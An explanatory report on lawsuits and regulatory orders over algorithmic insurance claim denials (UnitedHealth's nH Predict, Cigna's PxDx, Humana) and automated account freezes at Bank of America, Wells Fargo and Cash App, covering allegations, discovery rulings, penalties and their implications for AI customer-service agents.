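| UK account block or closure | None required before a block | Reasons, unless security or law prevents it | 90 days' notice of closure for newer contracts, with exceptions | Financial Ombudsman Service |

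## Court records in the suits over algorithmic claim denials

Patients usually can't find out whether an insurer's reviewers study each file or sign whatever the software suggests, though the insurer usually can. A lawsuit can help them find out, because a judge can order the insurer to hand over records. Since 2023, patients have sued UnitedHealth, Cigna and Humana, alleging that software replaced clinical judgment. The suits are proposed class actions, in which a few named plaintiffs ask to represent everyone harmed by the same practice. As far as is publicly known, no court has ruled on whether the allegations are true. The court files so far contain each side's account and judges' decisions about which claims may continue and which documents the plaintiffs may see.

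### What the patients allege about nH Predict

The fullest record comes from *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which began in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Lokken entered the hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that he had physical therapy in early July, that it received appeals on his behalf, and that his plan did not cover the care he received after the denial. It rejects the plaintiffs' account of how it made that decision.

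Judge John Tunheim's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, summarizes the plaintiffs' account. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict's estimate of a patient's needs in place of a physician's decision, regardless of what the treating doctor recommended, and that employees who deviated from the estimate risked losing their jobs. They also allege that staff had to keep stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, a target Ross and Herman also found in internal documents.

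In the complaint, the plaintiffs rely heavily on two allegations, that more than 90% of the company's claim denials are reversed on appeal and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures were right and the company knew them, it could have kept using a tool it knew to be inaccurate, because correcting the few cases that patients contested would cost very little. The plaintiffs separately allege that more than 80% of prior authorization denials are reversed.

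Both the reversal rate and the 0.2% appeal rate are uncertain. UnitedHealth answers that part of the reversal data seems to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market, and it denies that the prior authorization figure is true of its own denials. The 0.2% is also far below the rate across Medicare Advantage in 2022, when patients contested a little under 10% of denied prior authorization requests. The two rates may count different things, since one concerns claims and the other concerns requests made before care. The court has not addressed what a high reversal rate would prove about the denials nobody appealed.

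The plaintiffs also accuse UnitedHealth of undermining appeals. They allege that when a patient wins an appeal, the company promptly issues another denial, so the patient has to start again. The company allegedly pays if a patient persists to the late stages, which ends the case before it can reach a federal judge. UnitedHealth denies both allegations.

### How UnitedHealth describes the same tool

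UnitedHealth Group's account of its use of AI has changed over time. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Motions Hearing* (2024), its lawyer told the judge that the company strongly denied using AI in place of clinicians' individual decisions. According to Judge Tunheim's opinion the following February, the company denied using nH Predict at all. A year later, UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gave a fairly detailed description of how its staff use the tool.

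According to that description, naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, and about 122 medical directors, all physicians. A coordinator may approve care but not deny it. If the coordinator cannot establish that a stay is medically necessary, a medical director reviews the patient's clinical information against Medicare's criteria. New medical directors receive eight to twelve weeks of training. The company maintains that its medical directors decide without relying on nH Predict.

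Coordinators use the tool's predicted discharge date to plan ahead, such as by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment. They also use it to help choose when to check whether the patient still qualifies for coverage, although the company says that each coordinator sets the schedule by clinical judgment. They stopped using the tool for prior authorization in May 2023.

The timing of reviews affects when the question of ending coverage comes up. If nH Predict predicts a 17-day stay for Margaret, her coordinator might schedule a review for day 15. At that review, the coordinator either approves more time or sends the file to a medical director. The prediction would then have influenced when a doctor first considered ending her stay, even if that doctor never saw the number. This isn't necessarily improper, since someone has to check at intervals whether a patient still needs daily skilled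 care, and UnitedHealth points out that Medicare's own payment rules require periodic assessments.

Both sides therefore accept that the software predicts a length of stay and that people who handle the case see the prediction. They disagree about what happens next. The company's evidence is declarations from its own witnesses, Allysia Druga and Andrea Vogler, but the former employees who spoke to Ross and Herman described something different. One way to test the two accounts would be to compare the predicted date with the date coverage ended in many cases, and check whether the patients' conditions explain the matches.

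Individual accounts in the complaint also need checking. For example, plaintiff Frank Chester Perry alleged that UnitedHealth refused prior authorization for intensive rehabilitation, but the company responded that naviHealth's records show it granted the request.

### Why only the promise about clinicians survived

UnitedHealth asked Judge Tunheim to dismiss the suit. At that stage a judge assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim, so a suit can go forward without any proof of what the company did.

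The first obstacle was that none of the plaintiffs had a final decision from the Medicare Appeals Council, which patients must normally obtain before suing over Medicare benefits. Their lawyers argued that they were challenging how the company made decisions, not the denials themselves. The judge disagreed, since the plaintiffs were ultimately complaining that the company had refused coverage. He waived the requirement anyway because patients who had to pay for their own care or go without it had suffered harm that later payment could not repair. He also reasoned that if the company really did answer each successful appeal with a new denial and pay off the patients who persisted, finishing the process would be practically impossible.

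Gloria Bent's experience, a third denial soon after two successful appeals, resembles the first part of that allegation, though one family's case can't establish a general practice. The second part matters more for outside oversight, because an insurer can indefinitely keep judges from reviewing its methods by paying the claims of the few patients who get close to a federal court.

The second obstacle was federal preemption, which led the judge to dismiss five of the plaintiffs' seven state-law claims. The Medicare Act provides that federal standards for Medicare Advantage plans replace state law, except for state rules on licensing and insurers' solvency. Before 2003, the federal standards replaced only state laws that were inconsistent with them. Congress then deleted that condition, so the federal standards can now displace a state rule even when it imposes the same requirement. The five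 dismissed claims, for unjust enrichment, insurance bad faith, negligence, unfair insurance practices and unfair competition, would have required the court to judge how a Medicare plan should handle insurance claims.

The two surviving claims are breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing, which the law reads into contracts. UnitedHealth gives its members an Evidence of Coverage, which sets out the terms of the plan. According to the plaintiffs, UnitedHealth wrote in it that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care. InsuranceNewsNet's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that the judge noted that this passage did not mention artificial intelligence and treated the matter as one of "basic contract principles." He would only have to compare what the company wrote with what it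 did. He refused UnitedHealth's request to reconsider, but confirmed in June 2025 that the contract claims cover only breaches of the Evidence of Coverage.

The suit is therefore about who made the decisions, not whether each one was medically right. If a medical director had read Margaret's entire file and wrongly concluded that she could go home, she would have grounds for an appeal but probably no claim of this kind. The company might have broken its promise if software had ended her coverage, even on a day when she was ready to leave.

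The claim also depends on a sentence that the insurer wrote. A plan that never promised decisions by clinicians, or that changed the wording next year, would be harder to sue in this way. The federal rule that a health professional must review medical refusals would still apply, but CMS is responsible for enforcing it. The insurer's sentence also doesn't define how much a doctor must do before a decision counts as the doctor's own, or whether a coordinator who follows the software's date is making a decision as "clinical services staff", and nobody has yet ruled on either question.

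The same reasoning would apply to an AI customer-service agent. If the agent told Margaret's daughter that coverage was ending when nobody on the clinical staff had decided that, the family could cite the same promise. The promise would not be broken if the agent accurately passed on a physician's decision, even if the conversation went badly.

### What the court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose

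After the 2025 ruling, the case moved into discovery, when each side must give the other relevant documents. UnitedHealth proposed splitting discovery into two steps. The first would cover only whether the company had used nH Predict in place of physicians when it denied nursing-home coverage to the named plaintiffs, and the company would then ask for judgment on that question. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, who handles the pretrial disputes, rejected the proposal in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2025).

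UnitedHealth's plan might have ended a very expensive case early, but it would also have focused the case on a small number of files. A signature in each file might have looked like adequate review, and a pattern of deference to the software can only be seen across many patients.

The two sides kept disputing the scope of disclosure, and on March 9, 2026, Judge Elkins of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on seven categories of documents (*Order*, 2026). She granted at least part of the requests in all seven, although the trade publication Becker's reported that she had granted requests in six (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

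| Category | UnitedHealth must produce | The judge refused or limited |
|---|---|---|
| A. Policies and training | How it assesses and decides claims for skilled nursing care and trains its staff; all documents analyzing or discussing nH Predict | Other types of facility; documents on compliance with accepted medical standards |
| B. Development of the tool | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians, and who they were | Data, rules, source code and the medical guidelines behind it |
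| C. Purchase and finances | Documents on buying naviHealth to deal with claims for care after hospital, and on projected savings from those claims | The company's overall value, revenue and profits |
| D. Investigations | Government investigations of nH Predict or other AI used on claims for care after hospital | Internal investigations of other algorithms and AI tools |
| E. Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on care after hospital | Records of all other naviHealth employees |
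| F. Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and its members' names | Nothing |
| G. People behind the notices | Contact details of staff involved in ending coverage for 300 proposed class members; names of those who trained staff to use the tool | Staff involved in all other cases |

UnitedHealth also wanted to produce documents only from July 2019 onward, when it began using nH Predict for its own members. The judge ordered it to produce policies from January 2017 and personnel records from November 2017, because a change in denials, training or discipline after it adopted the tool could be circumstantial evidence of how the company used it. She cited the Senate investigators' finding that the company's denial rate for post-hospital care had more than doubled. That finding helped show that the older documents were relevant, but it does not establish that the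 software caused the increase, since UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time.

Some of the limits on discovery reflect how little the plaintiffs could see from outside the company. The company excluded rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals based on Druga's declaration that naviHealth does not use nH Predict there, and explained that the model's data come only from stays in skilled nursing facilities. The plaintiffs had no evidence to contradict this, so the judge accepted it. Her decision may well be correct, but it shows that in practice a plaintiff needs some evidence of where a company uses a system before getting documents about it.

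### Judging reliance without the source code

The refusal to order disclosure of data, rules and source code follows directly from the 2025 ruling. The judge reasoned that if the only question is whether clinicians made the decisions, the plaintiffs do not need to know how the model calculated its predictions. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, took the order as a sign that courts may require companies to disclose the inner workings of such tools. The order does cover documents that explain how nH Predict works. But without the model or its data, the plaintiffs' experts cannot enter Margaret's details, change her age or living situation and see what happens to the predicted date. They also cannot easily test whether the model is less accurate for some groups of patients than for others.

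They may not need to do so to win. If the records include the predicted dates, an expert could compare these with the dates on which coverage ended. Before the order, UnitedHealth said it had agreed or offered to provide claims data for the proposed class, a sample of its members' administrative files and counts of the notices the company had issued. However, the report forms it agreed to hand over were blank templates, which contain no predictions. How much an expert can compare will depend on whether the sampled files contain completed reports.

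The documents on money and incentives may reveal more than the code. Projected savings would show what UnitedHealth expected from buying naviHealth, and personnel records could show whether coordinators who recommended longer stays received worse evaluations. Either could support the claim that the prediction worked as a target, but evaluations that never mention predicted dates would support the company. UnitedHealth objected that trying to maximize profit is normal business and not evidence of bad faith. That is a reasonable point about the purchase as a whole, and the judge accepted a version of it when she refused the request for revenue and profit figures, but savings on these particular claims bear more directly on the dispute.

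Documents from the AI Review Board could show whether anyone inside the company audited the tool as a whole, and what they did if they found problems. The company argued that the board's work had nothing to do with a breach of contract, but the judge found it directly relevant. This was the only category of documents for which she gave the plaintiffs everything they asked for.

For the notices that end coverage, the company had named only the medical directors in the plaintiffs' own cases and nine people involved in training. It objected that a full list would include thousands of current and former employees. As a compromise, the judge required it to name the staff behind 300 cases, whom the plaintiffs' lawyers can question about how they worked. Their testimony could fill gaps in the documents, such as whether doctors saw the predicted date before they decided.

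Before the order, UnitedHealth had already produced more than 5,500 documents, totaling almost 55,000 pages. It needed longer than the 21 days the judge had allowed, and she moved the deadline from March 30 to April 29. Its lawyers attributed the delay to the volume of data and to records going back nearly nine years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

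The documents the company hands over also go to the opposing lawyers, not to the public. Georgetown Law's list of filings includes a joint motion in February 2026 about keeping material sealed and an order on sealing in July. A patient who receives a notice this week cannot use the documents, and a regulator would generally have to request them separately. Some may become public when the parties attach them to later motions or present them at a trial.

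A court could adapt an order like this one to a customer-service agent without much difficulty. Design goals, staff incentives and the records of an oversight board would be just as relevant if the disputed system talked to patients. But none of the seven categories covers recordings of conversations with patients, because nobody alleges that nH Predict spoke to anyone. In a suit over an agent, those recordings would probably be the main evidence, and the instructions and rules governing its answers would be harder to set aside as irrelevant than nH Predict's source code was.

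### The late defense and the calendar

The plaintiffs' choice of how to measure damages for their contract claims led to a new dispute in 2026. They argue that members overpaid for their plans because they thought they were buying decisions by clinicians and would not have paid as much if they had known about nH Predict. The plaintiffs call the overpayment a "price premium." Alternatively, they claim compensation for the losses that the broken terms caused.

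UnitedHealth invokes the filed-rate doctrine, which generally bars courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price a company has filed with its regulator. Medicare Advantage insurers submit detailed bids to CMS, and that process sets their premiums. If the doctrine applies, a judge could not rule that members should have paid less.

The company raised this defense more than a year after the deadline for adding one, according to Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). The plaintiffs pointed out that they had described their price-premium theory in July 2024 and again in September 2025. UnitedHealth contended that it had not understood the theory well enough until the two sides discussed it on April 30, 2026. It announced the defense two weeks later but did not ask for the court's permission until August 10. The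 plaintiffs also complained that the company had tried to make their consent a condition of handing over its CMS bids.

Judge Elkins nevertheless allowed the amendment after a 41-minute hearing on September 1 and issued no written decision, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). The amendment only lets UnitedHealth argue the defense. The plaintiffs could reply that the same court refused to apply the doctrine in an earlier insurance case because the insurer had not disclosed the disputed practice to the agency. The outcome in *Lokken* may therefore depend on what the company told CMS about nH Predict and whether anyone there reviewed it. The plaintiffs say they would have sought more evidence on this if they had known about the defense earlier.

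Losing the price-premium theory could make a class action harder, though it would not end the case. Experts might use plan prices to calculate an overpayment for many members at once, but the cost of a week of nursing care that a patient lost, or paid for herself, differs from person to person.

The proposed class consists of people whose benefits UnitedHealth denied, from November 2019 onward, because it used nH Predict. To identify them, the court would need a way to tell which denials the prediction caused, which is also the central question of the suit. A judge who thinks this requires reading thousands of files one at a time may refuse to certify the class. UnitedHealth argues that certification would be inappropriate.

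The plaintiffs' expert evidence is due on October 14, 2026. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave them until December 31 to seek class certification and required the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. After extending the expert deadline, the court issued another scheduling order on September 18, so the certification and trial dates may have changed. Three plaintiffs who appeared in their own names in the February 2025 ruling, Perry, Carol Clemens and William Hull, were represented by their estates by September 2026.

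### Cigna's PxDx and the meaning of a doctor's signature

The suits against Cigna concern a different kind of decision and a much simpler system, called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis." A bill from a doctor or laboratory includes one code for the procedure and another for the patient's diagnosis. PxDx checks whether the diagnosis is on Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses for that procedure. If it is, the bill can be paid automatically. If it isn't, the system sets the claim aside for denial, and a Cigna doctor signs the denial.

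Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 without opening the patients' files. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. They signed the denials in batches, so the average doesn't show how long a doctor spent on any single claim.

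Cigna disputes this account. It says that PxDx is a simple sorting tool, not an algorithm or artificial intelligence, and that it helps doctors get paid faster. It also says that no patient goes without care because of PxDx, since the review takes place after treatment. That timing distinguishes these cases from Margaret's, because a Cigna member who loses is billed for a test already done, while a patient in a nursing home may have to leave.

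The dispute over whether to call PxDx an "algorithm" matters less than it seems. A list that sorts pairs of codes into acceptable and unacceptable is a set of rules, and all of it could be inspected. The objection to PxDx is that a mismatch between two codes cannot show an unusual symptom or a doctor's reason for ordering a test. That information is in the medical record, which the reviewer is supposed to read.

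In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, filed in July 2023 in the federal court for eastern California, patients argue that their plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary. In 2025 the court let part of the suit continue, including the claim that Cigna had departed from those plan terms. The legal setting differs from that of *Lokken* because federal law on employer health plans governs much of the Cigna case, but both suits concern whether the company kept a written commitment about who decides.

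UnitedHealth Group noted in *Lokken* that the court in the Cigna case had considered a factual challenge to jurisdiction, in which a judge may look at evidence beyond the complaint. UnitedHealth challenged only the complaint itself, so the judge took the allegations as given. The difference matters when a company runs several systems and a patient knows that her claim was denied but not which process denied it. When the California suit began, Cigna said it could not confirm that PxDx had affected the plaintiffs. A patient whose claim went through another process was not injured by PxDx, and only the insurer's decision record can establish which process was used.

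Other patients brought a similar case, *Snyder v. Cigna*, in the federal court in Connecticut. In the California case, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Minute Order* (2026) sets a deadline of October 15, 2026, for the plaintiffs to ask the court to certify a class. Cigna's opposition is due on December 23 and the plaintiffs' reply on February 24, 2027, so the court is unlikely to rule on certification before then.

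PxDx may be a better guide than nH Predict to the risks of an agent acting on a fixed rule. An agent could explain a code mismatch to a customer, ask the doctor's office for a corrected code and resubmit the claim, which might fix many of these denials faster than an appeal. It could also turn away every customer whose codes don't match, which could be a large number of people. The Cigna files contain no evidence about which would happen.

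### The Humana suit and the state of proof

*Barrows v. Humana*, filed in federal court in Kentucky in 2023, accuses another Medicare Advantage insurer of relying on nH Predict. *The High-Stakes Healthcare AI Battles To Watch In 2026* (Albarazi, 2026) listed the case at the start of this year. The Minnesota disclosures may be indirectly relevant to it. UnitedHealth had objected that naviHealth's documents from before July 2019 could only concern other insurers' plans, because UnitedHealth was not yet using the tool for its own members, but Judge Elkins ordered it to search that period. The Humana plaintiffs have no automatic right to those documents, however, and would have to seek evidence in their own case.

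So far, the best-supported facts are those the companies concede. UnitedHealth accepts that nH Predict estimates the length of a stay and that coordinators use the estimate to plan discharges and help schedule reviews. Cigna accepts that PxDx matches codes and sorts claims. Neither has admitted that software made a decision a clinician should have made, and no court has found that it did. The reports by STAT and ProPublica are stronger evidence than allegations alone because the journalists obtained internal records and interviewed former employees, but nobody has yet cross-examined those employees or heard the companies' full explanation of the documents.

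A judge or jury may never decide the main question. Companies often settle class actions without admitting fault. A refusal to certify a class could also leave the question undecided, since few patients would pay for a federal lawsuit over one denied stay or one laboratory bill. In either case, the public might not learn whether the insurer's doctors had been reading the files, whether or not the insurer changed its practices.

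## Regulators' orders over automated account freezes

Three CFPB consent orders describe how companies restricted accounts and what happened to the people who objected. The bureau issued two of them in 2022, against Bank of America and Wells Fargo, and the third in January 2025, against Block, which runs the payment service Cash App. A consent order is a settlement in which the company accepts the regulator's terms, and none of the three companies admitted or denied the findings. The orders are stronger evidence than the complaint in *Lokken* because they follow official investigations in which the bureau could obtain internal documents, but no court has tested the findings.

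None of the systems held conversations with customers, although Cash App's automatic replies came fairly close.

### How Bank of America replaced investigations with a filter

During the pandemic, Bank of America paid out unemployment benefits on prepaid debit cards for 12 states. California did not pay the bank for this. According to American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims*, the bank earned transaction fees and other income from the cards. Investigating a theft from a card therefore cost the bank money, with little income to offset it.

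According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), when a cardholder reported a theft, staff could at first compare the place of the withdrawal with the cardholder's home and usual transactions, look at footage from the bank's own cash machines, and contact the cardholder. Reports surged in the summer of 2020, and on September 28 the bank began running them through a new fraud filter with three indicators. If a report met any of the three, the bank automatically decided that no error had occurred, without taking any of the earlier steps, and normally froze the account as well.

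The CFPB's order does not name the indicators, but the US District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (2025), from a class action over the same events, identifies one of them. It covered transactions in which someone had used the card's PIN, so any report of an unauthorized cash withdrawal met it, and a genuine victim of that kind of theft had no way to avoid it. The published copy of the court's order redacts the details of the other indicators.

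Lindsay McClure stated under oath that someone in Los Angeles withdrew $1,003 from her account while she was about 127 miles away, and that she told the bank this. The bank's letter closing her claim was dated one business day after she filed it. Under the old procedure, an investigator could have compared the two locations, but the bank had stopped making such checks.

The bank had reason to expect mistakes. In an internal presentation that September, it acknowledged that identifying fraud would take a detailed review of individual accounts, which "given the volume, is unmanageable." It used the filter for just over eight months and changed how it handled flagged accounts during that time.

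| Date | What the bank did |
|---|---|
| September 28, 2020 | Began denying flagged reports and freezing the accounts |
| October 4 to December 2, 2020 | Kept denying reports but, by mistake, did not freeze the accounts |
| About December 17, 2020 | Froze those accounts, except where a customer's request for reconsideration was pending or the bank had changed its decision |
| March 18, 2021 | Began blocking flagged cards in place of freezing accounts |
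| June 8, 2021 | Stopped using the filter, under a court injunction |

A cardholder with a frozen account could not withdraw benefits, and the bank refused new benefit payments into it. A blocked card did not work either, but the customer could have the block lifted by proving their identity to the bank. Freezes lasted weeks and sometimes months. Some people fell behind on phone and utility bills, and others faced eviction, foreclosure or the loss of a car.

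The CFPB counted about 188,000 reports that the bank had denied based on the filter's results alone. Under the order's definitions, the filter harmed the people who filed these reports. The order does not give the number of false reports the filter stopped, so nobody can calculate the filter's error rate from the order.

### The credits the bank took back

The bank also applied the filter to claims it had already investigated and paid. It reversed more than 11,000 permanent credits to Californians who had reported thefts between April and September 2020. Kuang Ting Chong received a letter dated September 2 telling him that his $1,000 credit was permanent. On October 4 the bank took the money back, which overdrew his account, and his next benefit payments went toward the negative balance. Two customers in San Luis Obispo described much the same sequence in The Tribune's *Bank of America froze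 SLO County residents' unemployment benefits because of fraud*.

The CFPB called the freezes "unfair" but classed these reversals as "abusive", a more serious label, because customers could not protect themselves once the bank had told them the matter was closed. Until at least December 2021, the bank corrected a reversal only if the customer asked. The reversals took the form of an audit of past decisions, but the bank reopened only those that had gone in the customer's favor, and no person looked at the evidence again.

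### A phone line that could not lift a freeze

Californians could report a theft only by phone, through a main call center that transferred them to the one division allowed to accept reports. From May 1 to July 1, 2020, callers nationwide waited nearly two hours on average to speak to someone in that division, and in the autumn they still waited more than an hour. Through September, an outside vendor staffed the division with fewer than 300 people. The bank promised round-the-clock help on its website, but the division closed at night and on Sundays.

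Customers with frozen accounts got little help even when they reached the bank by phone. The bank's denial letters in California did not mention the freeze, and some customers never received a separate notice of it. Call-center staff wrongly told some customers that the state had ordered the freeze. Stephanie Moore, who said she called at least 15 times in about six weeks, heard from one person that the state had taken her money back and from another that a glitch was responsible.

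To regain access, Californians generally had to prove their identity again to the state's Employment Development Department. In July 2020 that agency had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week, and in August it resolved 1% of incoming calls. Bank staff had met with the agency dozens of times that summer, but the bank did not tell the agency about the filter before switching it on.

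Until March 2021, the bank let customers bypass the agency if they complained of particular hardship through a legislator, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press, and the complaint reached its executives. Lawsuits also got results. McClure sued on January 26, 2021, and received a letter dated the next day that returned her $1,003, although her account stayed frozen for two more weeks. Some people at the bank could evidently review and correct a case, but the staff who answered the phone could not, and an AI agent that answered at once would not have changed that.

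### The penalties and the remedies

On July 14, 2022, the CFPB fined Bank of America $100 million. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million and issued its own restitution order (OCC, 2022).

The CFPB's order bars the bank from rejecting a report of theft or freezing an account solely because of an automated filter, and requires it to reasonably consider all the information relevant to a report. The bank must also let Californians prove their identity to it directly, including at a branch. It had to repay customers the money it had wrongly denied them, plus a lump sum for the harm of going without it. Anyone who had lost more could submit evidence to an independent administrator. The bureau's summary, *Bank of America, N.A* (2022), put the harm at hundreds of millions of dollars.

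These restrictions apply to unemployment benefit cards, so they don't directly help Tom, who has an ordinary checking account, even if he banks at Bank of America.

The filter had already been off for 13 months when the regulators acted, because customers had gone to court. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction* (2021), which used wording negotiated by the bank and the plaintiffs, barred the bank from using the filter's results to decide claims or freeze accounts. It also required the bank to reopen claims it had denied on that basis and to give written findings. The bank had to open a 24-hour line with staff trained to resolve challenges to blocked accounts, and average answer times could not exceed five minutes 90% of the time. Outsiders can check the answer-time requirement against phone records, which is much harder to do with a general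 duty to provide adequate service.

### Wells Fargo's freezes after employee review

The Wells Fargo case suggests that adding human review to an automated system is not enough. From at least 2011 to October 2016, the bank used an automated system to find accounts that might have received a fraudulent deposit. A CFPB press release blamed the freezes on a "faulty automated filter," but the agency's *Consent Order* (2022) states more precisely that the system identified accounts "for employee review." When the bank then believed a deposit was fraudulent, largely because of the system, it typically froze the whole account and the customer's other accounts.

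More than a million Wells Fargo customers lost access to their money for an average of at least two weeks, until the bank closed their accounts and returned what was left. The bank was providing them over $160 million, very roughly $160 each. The order does not record how long employees spent on each case or how often they disagreed with the system, so it does not show whether their review was careless. The regulator objected mainly to what the bank did after the review. A customer who deposited a doubtful $500 check could lose the use of an entire paycheck, even though the bank could have held only the $500.

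The order therefore requires Wells Fargo to hold the single deposit, or use some other restraint short of a full freeze, when that is reasonable and enough to prevent further fraud. The bank may still block every transaction when the circumstances justify it. The case also involved car loans and mortgages, so the bank's total penalty of $1.7 billion is a poor measure of how seriously the bureau took the freezes. In its response, Wells Fargo (2022) stressed that most of the matters were several years old and that the CFPB had recognized its faster progress since 2020.

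### Cash App's automatic replies

Cash App printed a customer-service number on its payment cards, but until February 2021 the number led to a recording that told callers to use the app. Many people searched online for a working number, and some found fake ones posted by criminals, who talked them into giving up control of their accounts. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), Block knew about the fake numbers but did not warn customers until late 2020.

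Customers who wrote through the app received template messages that Block called macros. One asked for information that the law does not require before an investigation, and Block might never investigate if the customer didn't supply it. "Pushback" macros told customers that nothing more could be done and closed the case, although nobody had dealt with the problem. Block sent "inquiry" macros in bulk to customers with old cases, asking whether the issue was still unresolved, which removed those cases from the queue until the customer wrote again.

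These messages are the closest thing in the three orders to what an AI customer-service agent might do. An agent would write more fluently and could vary its wording, but a count of closed cases would still include conversations that ended because the customer gave up. A vendor paid for each closed case would have profited from the pushback macro.

Block also sometimes refused a refund only because the payment came from a device regularly used with the account, or only because the customer had paid the same person before. If a thief made the payment from the victim's own unlocked phone, Block could refuse the refund for the first reason.

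Customers who had linked a bank card could try a chargeback, in which their own bank asks for the payment back. From 2019 to at least 2023, Block challenged at least 75% of the chargebacks it received for payments between individuals, without assessing whether the payment had been unauthorized. When the customer's bank asked a second time, Block nearly always gave in. Some banks did not ask again because doing so takes time and money, and between 2019 and 2022 Block avoided paying 25% to 36% of these requests. The plaintiffs in *Lokken* similarly allege that UnitedHealth relied on patients giving up, but the finding about Block came from a regulator's investigation and involved customers' banks giving up.

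When Block froze or closed an account, its only explanation was a general statement that the customer had violated its terms. It created an appeal process in about 2021 but did not tell the affected customers, and those who appealed successfully often waited weeks to get their accounts back. Block also failed to keep evidence of its compliance for the required two years, so an outside examiner would not have complete decision records. In at least 153,866 claims involving its payment card, Block took longer than 10 business days without giving the provisional credit that Regulation E requires.

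The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) fined Block $55 million and ordered it to pay at least $75 million in refunds and other compensation. Customers could qualify for compensation if Block had frozen their account for at least 14 days before releasing it and the account held at least $25, with exceptions for cases such as court orders. Block must also provide 24-hour customer service by live people, and an AI agent alone would not meet this requirement. Block agreed to comply, according to Engadget's *CFPB fines Block up to $175m over Cash App's lax fraud controls*.

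### The lawsuits that followed

The dispute continued after Bank of America made payments under the 2022 orders. In June 2025, the US District Court for the Southern District of California allowed cardholders to sue as a class, and in September an appeals court refused to hear the bank's challenge (Daily Journal, *9th Circuit denies Bank of America appeal in debit fraud class action*, 2025). The bank then asked the judge to rule in its favor without a trial, arguing that every class member had already received the full amount of their claim.

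On August 18, 2026, the judge denied nearly all of Bank of America's motion for summary judgment. More than 100,000 Californians can now take their main claims to trial, according to Daily Journal's *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud* (2026). *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion* (2026), published by the plaintiffs' law firm, Altshuler Berzon, reports that the plaintiffs may also seek triple and punitive damages because the judge saw a real factual dispute over whether the bank had acted with malice or oppression. A jury could still decide that it had not.

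A separate suit in Nevada has 123 named plaintiffs. In January 2026 a federal judge there allowed most of their claims to go ahead, according to Bloomberg Law's *BofA Stuck With Suit Over Nevada Prepaid Benefits-Card Program* (2026).

These suits depend on evidence that customers rarely have when a bank freezes an ordinary account. Azuri Moon learned only through the lawsuit that the filter had caused his 91-day freeze. Customers who do not know that software made the decision have little reason to look for others in the same position.

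### Three companies, and a quieter regulator

The orders are good evidence of how an entire process can fail. An ombudsman who hears Isabel's complaint sees one customer's calls and emails, while the CFPB could connect Bank of America's filter to the bank's staffing, letters and meetings with the state. The orders are a poor guide to how common such failures are, because regulators pursue companies they suspect and settlements don't compare those companies with others. The conduct is also old. Wells Fargo changed its practice years before its order, and Bank of America's filter was an emergency measure for one kind of card.

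New federal orders may be slow to come. The CFPB acted against Block four days before the change of administration in January 2025, and The Star's *US CFPB fines Cash App-parent Block over insufficient fraud protection* (2025) quoted an investment adviser who counted the action among the bureau's "last-minute moves." President Trump removed the bureau's director on February 1, and the new leadership told staff to stop most of their work. In March the bureau dropped a lawsuit it had filed in December against three large banks over fraud on the Zelle payment network.

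The end of the Wells Fargo order is weaker evidence of a retreat, because Wells Fargo (2025) announced it on January 28, while the previous director was still in office, and gave no reason for it.

Other regulators are still punishing banks, sometimes for restricting accounts too little. In October 2026, federal regulators fined Bank of America about $1.2 billion over weak money-laundering controls, including a failure to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions, according to International Business Times' *Bank of America Down*. That is more than five times the bank's combined fines over the benefit cards, though the earlier orders also required large payments to customers. Law360 Pulse's *BofA's $1.2B Compliance Failure Puts Board In Spotlight* reports that compliance staff had wanted to close one business customer's suspicious accounts in 2022, after more than 100 fraud complaints.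 State regulators had also ordered Block to pay $80 million over its money-laundering controls the day before the CFPB's order. A bank comparing these penalties could reasonably conclude that freezing the wrong account costs less than failing to restrict a suspicious one.

### The banks' defense of automatic freezes

Banks have a good argument for acting before anyone investigates. *BofA Ruling Opens Door To EFTA Online Wire Fraud Claims* (Dryhurst and Mezzino, 2026) describes a Bank of America customer who took a video call from someone posing as bank staff. During the call, the thief took control of his phone and moved $106,000 to another bank. The customer reported it within minutes, but the money had already left. An automatic block might have stopped the transfer, which no reviewer working through a queue could have done. Bank of America (2026) says it uses more than 50 AI models to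 detect fraud.

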